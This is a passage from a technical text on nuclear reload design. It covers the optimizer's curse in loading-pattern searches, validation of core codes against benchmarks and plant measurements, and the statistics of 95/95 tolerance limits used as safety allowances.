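*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that if people choose the option with the highest estimated value, they should expect it to be worth less than its estimate on average, even if the estimates are unbiased. An option can come first because it is good or because the error in its estimate happens to be favourable, and picking the highest estimate selects for both.

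To prove this, suppose that higher values are better and that each design's calculated value is its true value plus an error that averages zero. Let *b* be the design with the highest true value and *w* the one with the highest calculated value.

1. The calculated value of *w* is always at least as high as that of *b*, because *w* won.
2. The calculated value of *b* equals its true value on average.
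3. The true value of *b* is at least as high as that of *w*, because *b* is truly best.

So the calculated value of *w* is, on average, at least as high as its true value. In practice it is usually higher.

Auctions show a similar effect, the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01.

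#### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 loading patterns all have a true peaking factor of 1.50. The code's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5%. A search picks the pattern with the lowest calculated value.

If the errors are independent, the most favourable of 1,000 errors is on average 3.24 standard deviations from zero. The pattern the search selects therefore looks about 4.9% better than it is (3.24 × 1.5%), with a calculated peaking factor of about 1.43. Because all the patterns are equally good, the search has produced no real improvement.

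Real errors are not independent, because every calculation uses the same code and nuclear data. If the errors of any two patterns have a correlation of 0.9, then 90% of the variance comes from a shared error, which shifts all the patterns equally and cannot affect which one wins. Only the remaining 10% affects the choice. It has a standard deviation of √0.1 × 1.5%, or about 0.47%, so the winner looks about 1.5% better than it is (3.24 × 0.47%). *Decision System Engineering* gives the general formula for this overstatement as *m* × √(*V*(1 − *λ*)), where *V* is the variance of the error, *λ* is the shared fraction and *m* is the average maximum of as many independent standard normal draws as there are patterns.

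Suppose engineers have set a margin of 2.47%, or 1.645 standard deviations. For a pattern chosen at random, an unfavourable error would exceed this margin in 5% of cases. The winner's error has an average of about 1.5% and a standard deviation of about 1.4%, so it exceeds the margin in about 26% of cases. If the patterns' errors were independent, the winner's error would exceed the margin almost every time. Nuclear engineers set such margins with tolerance limits, which also account for how few measurements they have.

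The effect grows with the number of patterns, but slowly:

| Patterns compared | Overstatement, independent errors | Overstatement, correlation 0.9 | Chance of exceeding the margin, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 0.4% | 8% |
| 30 | 3.1% | 1.0% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 1.5% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 5.8% | 1.8% | 33% |

These illustrative numbers do not describe any particular code. They assume normal errors of equal size, the same correlation between every pair of patterns, and equally good patterns.

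The expected disappointment depends heavily on the last assumption. In their correction to the original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated it for three options. It is 0.85 standard deviations when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are spaced one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when they are spaced two apart. It shrinks because an option that is clearly better than the others tends to be chosen for its true value.

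Most patterns in a search are clearly bad, so far fewer could plausibly win than the search calculates. In Idaho's run of 2,500 patterns, only 40 met the limits, which would make the row for 30 patterns a better guide than the row for 1,000. But the larger run produced 903 acceptable patterns, and when a search is working well, the patterns in its later stages are nearly equal in quality.

#### Selection through a limit

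In the example, the search minimizes the peaking factor itself. Engineers more often look for the longest cycle among patterns whose calculated peaking factor is within the limit. The curse still applies, because the search can select a pattern that meets the limit only because the calculation underestimates its peaking factor.

Suppose the limit is 1.45. One pattern has a true value of 1.46, but the code calculates 1.445, so the search keeps this unsafe pattern. Another has a true value of 1.44, but the code calculates 1.455, so the search penalizes this safe pattern and drops it. The unsafe pattern may also have the longer cycle, since concentrating power in the middle of the core tends to use fuel better, and that makes the search more likely to select it.

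*WingBench* (2026), a test of how AI agents search for aircraft wing designs, describes the same problem. If the fast model that scores the wings misses a failure, the design isn't penalized for it and scores better than it should. The model's errors also vary most for wings unlike those in its training data, and optimization pushes designs toward such wings.

#### A measured case

*Scientific feedback reveals productive regimes beyond training conventions* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of gap in a smaller reactor problem. The task was to design a single fuel assembly with a multiplication factor *k* of 1.05 and low peaking factors. Each of its 264 rod positions could hold ordinary fuel or fuel containing gadolinium. A small language model proposed the layouts, and reinforcement learning adjusted the model according to the results.

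The team evaluated each layout with OpenMC, a code that follows individual simulated neutrons. Its results contain random noise, which shrinks as the number of neutrons increases. To save time, the team simulated so few neutrons per layout that the noise in *k* had a standard deviation of about 150 pcm. The team ran each of two training methods five times, trying 2,000 layouts per run, and took the best layout from each run.

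During the search, these ten layouts appeared to miss the target by an average of 44 pcm for one method and 40 pcm for the other. When the team recalculated them with 50 times as many neutrons, which reduced the noise to about 20 pcm, the average misses rose to 102 and 139 pcm. Noise with a standard deviation of 150 pcm produces an average miss of about 120 pcm, so the search had mostly found layouts whose noise happened to bring them close to the target. All ten were still within 500 pcm of the target, as the team required.

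The peaking factor for the hottest point, by contrast, improved on recalculation, falling from about 1.88 to 1.55. It is the highest of many noisy rod powers, so noise tends to inflate it. This made each layout look worse, whereas choosing among layouts made the winners' *k* look better. Engineers therefore have to work out the direction of the error separately for each quantity, because it depends on what the calculation selects.

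Simulating more neutrons could reduce the error here because it was random. The nodal codes used for reloads have no random error. They return the same answer, with the same error, each time they calculate the same pattern, so repeating the calculation cannot reveal the curse. Detecting it requires a measurement or a code with different errors.

#### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the value expected before the calculation. Suppose the true values of the candidate patterns have a standard deviation of 3%, and the independent errors have a standard deviation of 1.5%. The true values then account for 3²/(3² + 1.5²), or 80%, of the variance in the calculated values, so a pattern that looks 10% better than average is probably about 8% better.

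To apply this correction to a core, engineers would need to know how widely the true values vary among the patterns the search considered, and how much of the error those patterns share. Both are hard to estimate, and the variation changes as the search closes in on good patterns. The correction also does not remove the shared error. Widening the margin is cruder but requires less knowledge of the search.

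### What the validation data already include

Nuclear engineers have a good reply to this argument. Many of the measurements they use for validation come from operating reactors, whose cores had also been selected this way. If selection makes calculated peaking factors too low, the measured values should on average be higher than predicted. Engineers would see this as a bias and allow for it, even without knowing about the optimizer's curse.

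The selection was often extensive. Besides the annealing programs at US utilities, Jagawa, Yoshii and Fukao (2001) described a search program for boiling water reactors, the other main type of water-cooled reactor, in which the water boils inside the core. The program combined a form of tabu search with SIMULATE-3. In tests on real reload designs, its patterns were at least as good as those that engineers had optimized by hand. An engineer who compares 30 hand-designed patterns and keeps the best one also selects favourable errors.

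Operators mostly selected those cores with older codes, which weakens the reply. A search favours patterns that its own code makes look better than they are. A new code may have different errors on the same patterns, and to the extent that it does, the old cores are close to a random sample of its errors. For example, Studsvik had to submit its evidence for CASMO5 and SIMULATE5 before the NRC could approve them, so engineers had probably chosen most of the cores in that evidence with earlier codes.

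The data include more of the selection effect when the old and new codes' errors are more strongly correlated. In the worked example with correlated errors, selection made the winner look about 1.5% better than it was. Suppose the part of the error that varies from pattern to pattern has a correlation of 0.5 between the two codes. Cores selected with the old code would then show a selection effect of only about 0.8% in the new code's predictions. If engineers corrected for that bias alone, they would account for only half of the effect they should expect when searching with the new code. Codes from the same developer often share methods and nuclear data, so the true correlation may be higher, but engineers would have to measure it.

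Newer searches may also compare more patterns than older ones, and they can reach kinds of design that the validation data do not cover. In the work by Lee and colleagues, all 10,000 training layouts had 16 gadolinium rods, while the ten selected layouts had between 28 and 35. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an extreme mathematical example. A model is accurate on the available data, but using it leads to choosing the maximum level of a treatment, where the predicted result is excellent and the true benefit is zero.

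For a new evaluation code, the most direct evidence comes from cores that engineers selected with that code and then measured in operation. None exist when the code is first approved, and each plant adds only one per cycle. Until there are enough, engineers can compare the new code with a slower, more accurate one on both the winning patterns from the new search and patterns picked at random from the same search. If the new code's errors are more favourable for the winners, the difference is an estimate of how much extra margin the search has used up.

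## Testing the evaluation code on benchmark problems

Comparing a new code with a slower one is only useful if the slower one deserves more trust. Engineers establish that trust, for both codes, with benchmark problems. A benchmark problem is a fully specified case with a trusted answer, calculated or measured. Engineers run the code on the case and examine the difference. There are four main kinds:

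| Benchmark | Source of the trusted answer | Possible causes of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problem | A very accurate solution with prescribed cross sections | The method of solving the equations |
| Higher-order code | A slower code, often with the same nuclear data | The method, and averaging over energy and space |
| Critical experiment | Measurements on a small test core | All of the above, the nuclear data, and the measurement |
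| Operating reactor | Measurements at a power plant | All of the above, burnup, temperatures, and gaps in plant records |

The tests in the lower rows are closer to real use, but a difference there is harder to explain, and two errors can cancel each other out. *VERA-CS Verification & Validation Plan* (Downar, 2017) therefore recommends testing each part of a code system thoroughly before testing the combination. VERA-CS is a detailed core simulator from a US research consortium. Its developers found that a simplified formula for fuel temperature was off by up to 20 degrees, which could shift reactivity by 50 to 60 pcm. Changing the boron in the water by only 5 or 6 parts per million (ppm) has the same effect, so the error could easily go unnoticed in a comparison with a whole plant.

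### Mathematical problems

A mathematical benchmark specifies the geometry and the cross sections, so a code's result can differ from the reference solution only because of how the code solves the equations or how someone set up the case. In the IAEA three-dimensional reactor problem, a classic test for nodal codes, the code must solve the diffusion equation with two energy groups for a simplified core with control rods. A code can match the reference solution exactly even if the diffusion equation describes a real core poorly.

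C5G7 tests codes that solve the more exact transport equation. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Benchmark on Deterministic Transport Calculations Without Spatial Homogenisation* (2003) gives the specification and first results. The problem has four assemblies beside a layer of water, two with uranium fuel and two with mixed oxide (MOX), a fuel made with plutonium. Together they hold 1,056 fuel rods. The organizers supplied every cross section, in seven energy groups, and calculated the reference answer with a Monte Carlo code, which follows individual neutrons as OpenMC does.

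Seventeen teams submitted 20 solutions for the two-dimensional version. Their values of *k* were off by about 0.08% on average, or roughly 70 pcm. Only three of these values fell within the reference's 98% confidence interval, but that interval was extremely narrow. The rod powers were less accurate. Only three solutions kept the error below 1% for every rod, and five had at least one rod off by 5% or more. An error of that size in the hottest rod would matter a great deal for the designs described earlier, some of which came within 1 or 2% of a peaking limit.

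One number cannot summarize 1,056 errors, so the organizers used several. The simplest was the average size of the percentage errors. Another weighted each error by the power of the rod:

*MRE* = Σ |*e*ₙ| *p*ₙ / (*N* × *p*avg)

Here *e*ₙ is the percentage error for rod *n*, *p*ₙ is its power, *N* is the number of rods and *p*avg is their average power. This measure gives little weight to errors in low-power rods, which are less likely to reach a limit. But any average error can be small even when the error for one important rod is large.

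The results also depended on the settings. The organizers attributed the errors partly to how coarsely teams had divided up space and the directions of neutron travel. Some teams also submitted solutions with coarser divisions, and these were almost always much less accurate. A benchmark result therefore supports a code only at the settings tested. An engineer who coarsens the settings to speed up a search will usually get less accurate results from the same code.

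A code that is accurate on an easy benchmark may be less accurate on a harder one. A later extension of C5G7 added control rods, which make the power vary more sharply across the core. Orsi (2004), in *TORT Solutions to the Three-Dimensional MOX Neutron Transport Benchmark Problem*, reported errors in *k* of 0.06% without inserted rods, and 0.17% and 0.67% in the two cases with them. TORT's error in *k* was about ten times larger in the hardest case than in the case without inserted rods.

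Studsvik ran its lattice code CASMO5 on C5G7 as part of the evidence it sent to the NRC. The NRC found very good agreement with the reference value of *k* and concluded that the code's transport method was correct. The test did not cover the nuclear data. The C5G7 organizers had derived their cross sections from simplified calculations of single rods, which they acknowledged introduced errors compared with a more detailed calculation of the same fuel. They accepted these errors because everyone was solving the same artificial problem.

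### Comparison with a higher-order code

Monte Carlo codes can represent the geometry in detail and treat neutron energy as continuous, so they avoid most of the averaging in a lattice or nodal code. They are the usual choice for a higher-order code, which is slower but makes fewer approximations. Engineers can use one to test the evaluation code on almost any fuel and operating condition, including those nobody has measured.

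Studsvik compared CASMO5 with the Monte Carlo code MCNP6 for assemblies with 14 × 14 to 17 × 17 rod positions. The cases covered enrichments from 2.5 to 5%, boron concentrations up to 2,500 ppm, and water temperatures from 21 to 327 °C. The comparison included the changes in reactivity from heating the water or the fuel, adding boron, and inserting control rods. Designers need these changes to calculate quantities such as the moderator temperature coefficient and the shutdown margin. The NRC saw no large systematic differences that needed further investigation, although its public evaluation leaves out the figures.

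When the NRC staff asked AREVA to compare its code with another, AREVA pointed to a comparison with a Monte Carlo code for assemblies containing gadolinium. The two codes' rod-by-rod fission rates differed by about 0.3% at first, 0.2% once the gadolinium had burned away, and 0.4% at very high burnup. The Monte Carlo results had random noise of about 0.3%, which may account for most of the difference.

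The NRC staff concluded that uncertainties measured on fresh fuel were not necessarily large enough for burned fuel. They accepted AREVA's figure anyway, because the difference did not exceed its starting value until a burnup of about 50 gigawatt-days per tonne, and they did not expect assemblies that old to contain the hottest rods. This reasoning is sound for conventional loading patterns, but it could fail if an optimizer placed old fuel somewhere unusual, so engineers would need to check where the hottest rods are.

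#### When both codes share an error

IFBA, a type of burnable absorber, is a thin boron coating on the fuel pellets. No critical experiments were available to test how CASMO5 handles it, so Studsvik made additional comparisons with MCNP6. Both codes used the same US nuclear data library, ENDF/B-VII.1, which was a sensible way to isolate differences in modelling. But if the library had the wrong absorption rate for boron, both codes would have been wrong by about the same amount, and the comparison would not have revealed the error. The plant data in Studsvik's submission did include cores with IFBA, which provided an indirect check against measurements.

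Codes being compared can share inputs and modeling simplifications as well as nuclear data. Raine (2012), in *Validation of B&W mPower Core Design Methods*, compared Studsvik's codes with the Monte Carlo code MCNPX for a proposed small reactor. The NRC had asked whether the codes were adequate for small cores, which are more sensitive to the reflector (the water and steel around the fuel that send some escaping neutrons back). Raine took the temperatures and densities for the Monte Carlo model from the output of SIMULATE-3, one of the Studsvik codes being tested. Both models also used the same simplified material mixtures for the reflectors above and below the core.

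These choices made it easier to compare how the codes calculated neutron behaviour, and the codes agreed closely. But the comparison could not reveal an error in the temperatures or show whether the simplified reflectors were accurate. Raine's conclusion that the codes were "fully validated" for the reactor is too strong, since the main evidence was agreement with another code rather than with measurements.

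### Critical experiments

In a critical experiment, operators adjust a variable such as the water level or boron concentration until the true value of *k* is 1. If the code calculates 1.003, there is an error in the method, the nuclear data or the description of the experiment.

Engineers can look up many of these experiments in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Criticality Safety Benchmark Evaluation Project (ICSBEP) Handbook* (2025). It has more than 84,000 pages and specifies 5,184 configurations that were critical, nearly critical or subcritical. Its main users are engineers who must prevent accidental chain reactions during the storage and handling of nuclear material. The project's reviewers go back to the original documents and, where they can, talk to people who took part in the experiments or know the facility, according to the agency's *International Criticality Safety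 Benchmark Evaluation Project (ICSBEP)*.

Only some of the handbook is relevant to a power reactor. Percher (2025) lists 1,827 configurations with low-enriched uranium, about a third of the total, and many of the others use highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Engineers can also disagree about whether an experiment is good enough to use, as they did over experiments from Russia's Kurchatov Institute in the 2026 decision on higher-enriched fuel.

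#### Two series from Babcock & Wilcox

Studsvik used two series of experiments by the reactor vendor Babcock & Wilcox to test CASMO5. In the 1810 series, each core was roughly a 5 × 5 array of assemblies like those in US power reactors, at 25 °C. Some cores contained gadolinium rods or control rods. The NRC reports that the calculated *k* was within 1% of the measured value and that errors in the fission rates were well below 1%. The bound on *k* is loose, since 1% of *k* is about 1,000 pcm. The agreement in fission rates is stronger evidence that the code can predict how power varies from rod to rod.

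The 21 configurations in the 1484 series tested how well the code handled neutrons escaping from the core. One core had 458 identical rods in a rough circle and lost many neutrons through its sides. Another had 1,764 rods in a square and lost less than half as many. The rest imitated fuel in storage, and nine of them had boron-containing aluminium sheets between the assemblies.

For some of the storage cases, the calculated values of *k* varied more than expected. Nobody knew exactly how much boron the sheets contained, and the results were very sensitive to it. Studsvik repeated the calculations with less boron, which raised *k* and reduced the scatter. This suggests that the boron records were wrong rather than the code, but adjusting a poorly known input can often improve the agreement whatever the real cause. The experiments with boron sheets are therefore weaker evidence than the others.

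#### Why a correct *k* is not enough

*k* is a single number for a whole core, so errors in different places can cancel. When the NRC reviewed AREVA's lattice code, it noted that this cancellation might hide a systematic error even across a wide range of experiments. The NRC staff asked for maps of the error in each rod's fission rate. In a few cases the code had identified the wrong rod as the hottest, although that rod's power was usually close to the true peak.

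Measurement uncertainty limits how small an error these maps can reveal. The Babcock & Wilcox fission rates had an average uncertainty of about 1%, with higher uncertainty for some rods. AREVA's code agreed better with newer experiments than with older ones, perhaps because the newer measurements were more precise.

Measurements can reveal an error that many codes share, which comparing the codes only with one another might not expose. In 1999 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2003) launched a benchmark based on VENUS-2, an experimental core containing MOX fuel. The overall results were encouraging, but the calculations overestimated fission rates in the MOX rods and slightly underestimated them in the uranium rods. The agency organized a second, three-dimensional exercise to investigate.

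#### Heat and burned fuel

Studsvik partly addressed the difference between cold test cores and hot power reactors by using 89 configurations from KRITZ-3, a Swedish facility that could heat its core to 245 °C. The NRC counts 160 critical configurations in Studsvik's evidence, so more than half came from this one facility. A systematic error in KRITZ-3's records or instruments could therefore affect most of the 160 cases.

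To test predictions for burned fuel, engineers cut samples from used rods and measure the amount of each isotope. Studsvik compared CASMO5 with hundreds of such measurements. Some came from the Yankee Rowe reactor in Massachusetts, but the published records did not give each rod's power history, so the NRC used the comparison only to check trends for isotopes that are sensitive to power and did not expect close agreement. A reload needs both these measurements, which test whether a code correctly predicts how the fuel's composition changes as it burns, and critical experiments, which test whether the code correctly calculates how neutrons behave in a known composition.

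### Operating reactors

Plant data test the whole chain of calculation, from the nuclear data to the core's behaviour over a cycle. Many of these data are confidential, but a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology persuaded a utility to release some on condition that the utility remain anonymous. *Benchmark for Evaluation And Validation of Reactor Simulations* (Horelik, Herman and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting benchmark, known as BEAVRS.

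BEAVRS covers the first two cycles of a pressurized water reactor. It specifies the fuel, the loading patterns and many of the structures inside the vessel. The measurements include startup tests at almost zero power, the boron concentration needed to keep the reactor critical during each cycle, and detector readings from 58 assemblies.

Downar reports that VERA-CS predicted a boron concentration of 958 ppm at startup of the first cycle, while the plant needed 975 ppm. At full power the largest difference was 40 ppm, or roughly 400 pcm. After startup, the calculated power distribution across the core usually differed from the detector readings by 1 to 1.5%. The reactivity differences were several times the average error on C5G7, which is unsurprising because modeling an operating plant involves many more possible sources of error.

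#### What the NRC's BEAVRS result compared

Studsvik also used BEAVRS, comparing SIMULATE5, its nodal code, with a larger and more detailed CASMO5 calculation of the same two-dimensional core. The NRC notes that the difference between the two exceeded 50 pcm at only one point in the cycle. This difference measures the error introduced by the nodal approximations, not how close either code came to the plant's measurements, so it does not show that SIMULATE5 is more accurate than VERA-CS. CASMO5 also supplies the cross sections for SIMULATE5, so both would share any error in them.

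Studsvik compared predictions with measurements from real plants, using the 63 cycles of data mentioned earlier, which came from five sites. The reactors ranged from 1,650 to 3,650 megawatts of heat, with fuel enrichments from 2.15 to 4.95%. The comparison covered boron concentrations, control rod effects, temperature coefficients and detector readings. Studsvik also simulated three changes in power during operation. In one, a plant dropped to about 40% power for 65 hours and then returned to full power. The predicted boron concentration stayed within 32 ppm of the measured one.

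Even this much data could not directly test the power of the hottest rod, which matters most for many limits, because most power reactors have no instrument that measures individual rods. Studsvik therefore had to combine the error in the detector readings, which indicate assembly power, with the error in the ratio of rod power to assembly power. It estimated the second error from critical experiments and comparisons between codes. The next section explains how engineers combine such errors into an allowance.

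#### Problems with plant records

Because nuclear plants are run to make electricity, their records often lack details that a benchmark needs. Horelik and colleagues warn that the BEAVRS benchmark does not include all the necessary data, so analysts have to make their own assumptions. Two teams using the same code could therefore get different answers.

The list of revisions shows that the documentation also contained mistakes. In 2016 the group corrected a boron concentration for the second cycle from 1,237 to 1,273 ppm. The 36 ppm difference is nearly as large as the worst disagreement between VERA-CS and the plant in the first cycle. Anyone who tested a code against the old number might have searched for an error in a working code, or accepted a faulty code because it matched the misprint.

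Downar describes similar trouble with Watts Bar, a plant in Tennessee. Over 12 cycles, the boron predictions of VERA-CS differed from the measurements by an average of 23 ppm. In the seventh cycle, deposits had probably built up on the fuel and shifted the power. Some later cores contained rods for producing tritium, whose exact composition is classified, so the analysts had to approximate it. For the first three cycles, they lacked data on how much of the boron was boron-10, the isotope that absorbs neutrons well. When they left out those three cycles and the seventh, whose data were less reliable, the average difference rose to 32 ppm, but the spread shrank from 20 to 15 ppm.

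Codes may also agree with one another more closely than with the plant. *Verification and Validation of the VANGARD Pinwise Nodal Code with Analyses of BEAVRS* (Jeon and Kochunas, 2026) reports that VANGARD's boron predictions at full power were within 35 ppm of the measurements and within 10 ppm of other detailed codes. Shared nuclear data, shared mistakes in the specification or errors in the measurements could each explain the larger difference from the measurements. Anyone who estimated the likely error from the agreement among codes alone would underestimate it by a factor of about three.

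### Tuning and blind benchmarks

Developers can adjust many settings in a code, such as how finely it divides the core or which correction it applies near the reflector. If they keep adjusting until the code matches a benchmark, the match is no longer independent evidence that the code will be accurate on other problems. A developer who tries 20 combinations of settings and keeps the best one selects partly for errors that happen to cancel on that benchmark, as in the optimizer's curse.

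Downar proposed limits for judging new comparisons between VERA-CS and plants, including 20 ppm of boron at zero power and 35 ppm at full power. A result outside the limits would trigger a review before it joined the validation data. This is a good way to catch mistakes, but if analysts re-examine only the poor results, they will correct only the mistakes that make the code look bad, which biases the validation even if nobody intends to cheat. Checking a random sample of the good results just as carefully would reduce this bias.

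A blind benchmark prevents developers from tuning a code to the answer. The organizers publish the specification but withhold the measurements until every team has submitted its predictions. Teams can then adjust their models to find out what went wrong, but their original predictions stay on record.

The Nuclear Energy Agency organized such a test in 2009 and 2010 with the Swedish utility Vattenfall. Teams simulated hot and cold water mixing at a T-shaped pipe junction, where rapid temperature changes can crack the metal. Vattenfall had measured the flow in a laboratory, and the teams submitted their simulations before they saw the measurements. Organizers could use the same procedure for a critical experiment or a reactor cycle.

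A set of measurements can serve as a blind test only once. C5G7 and BEAVRS are public, so anyone developing a code today can look up the answers. The measurements for Studsvik's 63 cycles already existed when it ran the calculations. That does not show that Studsvik tuned its codes to them, but unlike a blind test, the comparison could not rule it out. Developers can partly make up for this by setting aside the measurements from some cycles and looking at them only after they have finalized the code. Each reload also provides a new test, because engineers have to predict its startup measurements before anyone can make them.

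A team can do poorly on a blind benchmark because it misread the specification or chose bad settings, even if the code is sound. The result is still useful for qualification, because an operator depends on the engineers who run the code as well as on the code itself.

### Keeping the evidence valid when the code changes

Benchmark results apply only to the version of the code that produced them, so engineers also need rules for controlling changes. In the United States, Appendix B to the NRC's regulation 10 CFR 50 sets quality assurance requirements for safety-related work at nuclear plants, including that someone other than the original designer check a design. NQA-1, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, gives more detailed requirements, including how to document and test software, control its versions and deal with errors. Developers commonly rerun a fixed set of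 cases after each change to see whether any answers have changed. The NRC may also add conditions for a particular code. It requires Studsvik to ensure that the approved allowances for error are still large enough after adding a feature or correcting an error. For AREVA's system, any change to the module that calculates water flow and temperature requires a new comparison with data from several plants and cycles.

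## Turning the code's errors into safety factors

Benchmark tests give engineers a list of differences between predictions and trusted values. Before they can rely on a prediction for a new core, they have to turn that list into an allowance for how far the true value could reasonably be from the calculated one. In Studsvik's method for CASMO5 and SIMULATE5, which the NRC approved in 2017, engineers first calculate an uncertainty factor from the errors seen so far. They then choose a reliability factor, which is at least as cautious, and apply it to the predictions for later cores.

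### From differences to a tolerance limit

The uncertainty factor comes from a tolerance limit, a bound that covers a stated share of a code's errors with a stated confidence. The usual standard is 95/95, which means 95% of the errors with 95% confidence. Engineers need the confidence level because they have only a sample of the errors. If many teams each calculated a limit from their own sample, about 95% of the limits would cover at least 95% of all errors.

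Studsvik's procedure is as follows:

1. Collect the differences between prediction and reference. For most quantities, the difference is *d* = 100 × (predicted − reference)/predicted, so a positive value means that the code's answer was too high. For reactivity and temperature coefficients, engineers use the plain difference, without dividing.
2. Calculate the mean *X̄* and the standard deviation *s* of the differences.
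3. Check whether the differences follow a normal distribution, using the Shapiro-Wilk test at a significance level of 0.01. At that level, the test wrongly rejects truly normal data about once in 100 times.
4. If the data pass, set the lower limit at *X̄* − *Ks* and the upper limit at *X̄* + *Ks*, where *K* depends on the number of observations.
5. If they fail, sort the differences and use one near the end of the list as the limit.
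6. Convert the limits into factors.

Each limit is one-sided, so up to 5% of errors may lie below the lower limit and another 5% above the upper one. This is acceptable because a safety check usually depends on an error in only one direction.

#### Where *K* comes from

If engineers knew the true mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the errors, they could set the upper limit at *μ* + 1.645*σ*, which covers exactly 95% of a normal distribution. They know only *X̄* and *s*, either of which may be too low by chance. *K* therefore has to be large enough that *X̄* + *Ks* reaches *μ* + 1.645*σ* in 95% of samples. Rearranging that condition gives

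(1.645√*N* + *Z*) / (*s*/*σ*) ≤ *K*√*N*

Here *N* is the number of observations and *Z* = √*N*(*μ* − *X̄*)/*σ*, which has a standard normal distribution. The left-hand side follows a known distribution, the non-central *t* distribution, with *N* − 1 degrees of freedom and a non-centrality parameter *δ* = 1.645√*N*. Setting *K*√*N* equal to the value that this distribution stays below 95% of the time gives

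*K* = *t*(0.95; *N* − 1, *δ*) / √*N*

#### A worked example

The worth of a control rod is the reactivity it removes when it is fully inserted. Suppose engineers have compared 30 predicted rod worths with measurements. The mean difference is +0.5%, the standard deviation is 1.5%, and the data pass the normality test. For 30 observations, *K* is 2.220, so

- lower limit = 0.5 − 2.220 × 1.5 = −2.83%
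- upper limit = 0.5 + 2.220 × 1.5 = +3.83%

Engineers reverse the signs when they turn the limits into multipliers. A difference of −2.83% means the code's prediction was too low, so the true worth was 1.028 times the prediction. A difference of +3.83% means the true worth was 0.962 times the prediction.

The choice of multiplier depends on which error would be dangerous. If the rods are weaker than predicted, the shutdown margin is smaller than calculated. So when the code predicts that the rods will remove 6,000 pcm, the designer may count on only 5,772 pcm (6,000 × 0.962). A rod ejection is more severe if the rod is stronger than predicted, so for that accident the designer multiplies the rod's predicted worth by 1.028.

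With fewer measurements, the allowance must be larger even if the spread is the same. The table shows this for a standard deviation of 1.5%. The last column gives the value engineers would use from a sorted list if the data were not normal.

| Observations | *K* | Allowance (*K* × 1.5%) | Limit from sorted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.911 | 4.4% | Not possible |
| 30 | 2.220 | 3.3% | Not possible |
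| 60 | 2.022 | 3.0% | Worst value |
| 100 | 1.927 | 2.9% | 2nd worst |
| 500 | 1.763 | 2.6% | 17th worst |
| Unlimited | 1.645 | 2.5% | 95th percentile |

Going from 10 to 30 measurements cuts the allowance by about a quarter, but going from 100 to 500 cuts it by less than a tenth. After the first few dozen measurements, making the code more accurate usually reduces the allowance more than adding data does.

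The NRC was using such tables long before Studsvik's application. Its *Regulatory Guide 1.126* (1977) deals with fuel densification, the pellet shrinkage described earlier. Manufacturers heat a sample of pellets to 1,700 °C for 24 hours and measure how much denser they become. To calculate the temperature of a single pellet, analysts need a limit that covers 95% of individual pellets, which for a sample of 30 is 2.22 standard deviations above the sample mean. But a gap in a column of fuel depends on the combined shrinkage of many pellets, so analysts need a limit only on the average of a production lot, which for a sample of 30 is 0.31 standard deviations above the sample mean.

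Confusing the two would be a serious mistake in a core calculation. In the rod worth example, an allowance of 0.31 standard deviations would cover the code's average error, but more than a third of individual rods would fall outside it.

### When the errors are not normal

In Studsvik's data from 63 operating cycles, the errors in total control rod worth and in the temperature coefficient passed the normality test, but the errors in core reactivity failed it at every plant. Most of the data on power distribution either failed or exceeded the test's limit of 5,000 observations, and Studsvik treated those larger sets as not normal.

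Errors can fail the test without being large or erratic, because with thousands of observations it can detect a slight departure from a normal distribution that would hardly change the limit. A misleading pass is more worrying. A sample of ten may pass because it is too small to reveal that large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies, and *K* would then be too low. NuScale Power's *Nuclear Analysis Codes and Methods Qualification* (2018), which applied the same codes to a new small reactor, combined three normality tests with plots of the data. This helps, although no test can detect much in a sample of ten.

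For data that are not normal, engineers sort the *N* differences and use the *m*th worst as the limit. They choose the largest *m* for which

Σ (from *i* = *m* to *N*) C(*N*, *i*) × 0.05^*i* × 0.95^(*N*−*i*) ≥ 0.95

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *N*. The left-hand side is the probability that at least *m* of the *N* errors come from the worst 5% of all possible errors. If they do, the *m*th worst error in the sample is itself in that worst 5%, so it covers the other 95%. For *m* = 1, the condition becomes 1 − 0.95^*N* ≥ 0.95, which requires at least 59 observations. The table in the 1977 guide goes up in steps, so the guide gives the minimum as 60.

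Studsvik's largest set had 187,882 comparisons between predicted and measured detector readings, and the limit was the 9,239th most negative difference. The formula behind this limit assumes that the errors are independent, but readings from the same core share plant records, fuel data and calculation errors, so the limit is less precise than such a large sample would normally make it. If all the errors within a cycle were identical, 63 cycles would provide at most 63 independent observations, and the limit would have to be the worst of them. The real errors lie somewhere between fully independent and identical within each cycle. Studsvik also analysed each plant separately, which is a useful check because a limit that varied a lot between plants would suggest that the combined figure is too optimistic for some of them.

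### Which data to include

The factor also depends on which comparisons engineers leave out. Studsvik excluded groups of control rods worth 300 pcm or less. An error of 20 pcm is 2% of a group worth 1,000 pcm but 10% of one worth 200 pcm, so including the weakest groups would have widened the percentage limit for all the others. Studsvik also excluded detector comparisons when both the predicted and measured values were below the core average, because measurements there are less accurate and those assemblies are unlikely to contain the hottest fuel rod.

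Both exclusions have good physical reasons, but both also tend to reduce the allowance, so a reviewer should ask whether the developer set each rule before seeing its effect. Requiring both the measured and predicted values to be below average is a sensible precaution, because dropping every assembly with a low prediction would have removed the cases in which the code failed to predict a hot assembly.

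The method also makes the allowance larger than the code's own error requires, because the differences between calculated and measured values include measurement errors as well as the code's. Measurements of boron in the water, for example, are uncertain by about 10 ppm, which is worth roughly 100 pcm. If the code's errors have a standard deviation of 1.2% and the independent measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.9%, the differences will have a standard deviation of 1.5%. This surplus gives some protection against a search program selecting designs for which the code's errors are favourable, but Studsvik's procedure has no separate step for that effect, so nobody has shown that the surplus is large enough.

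### From the uncertainty factor to the reliability factor

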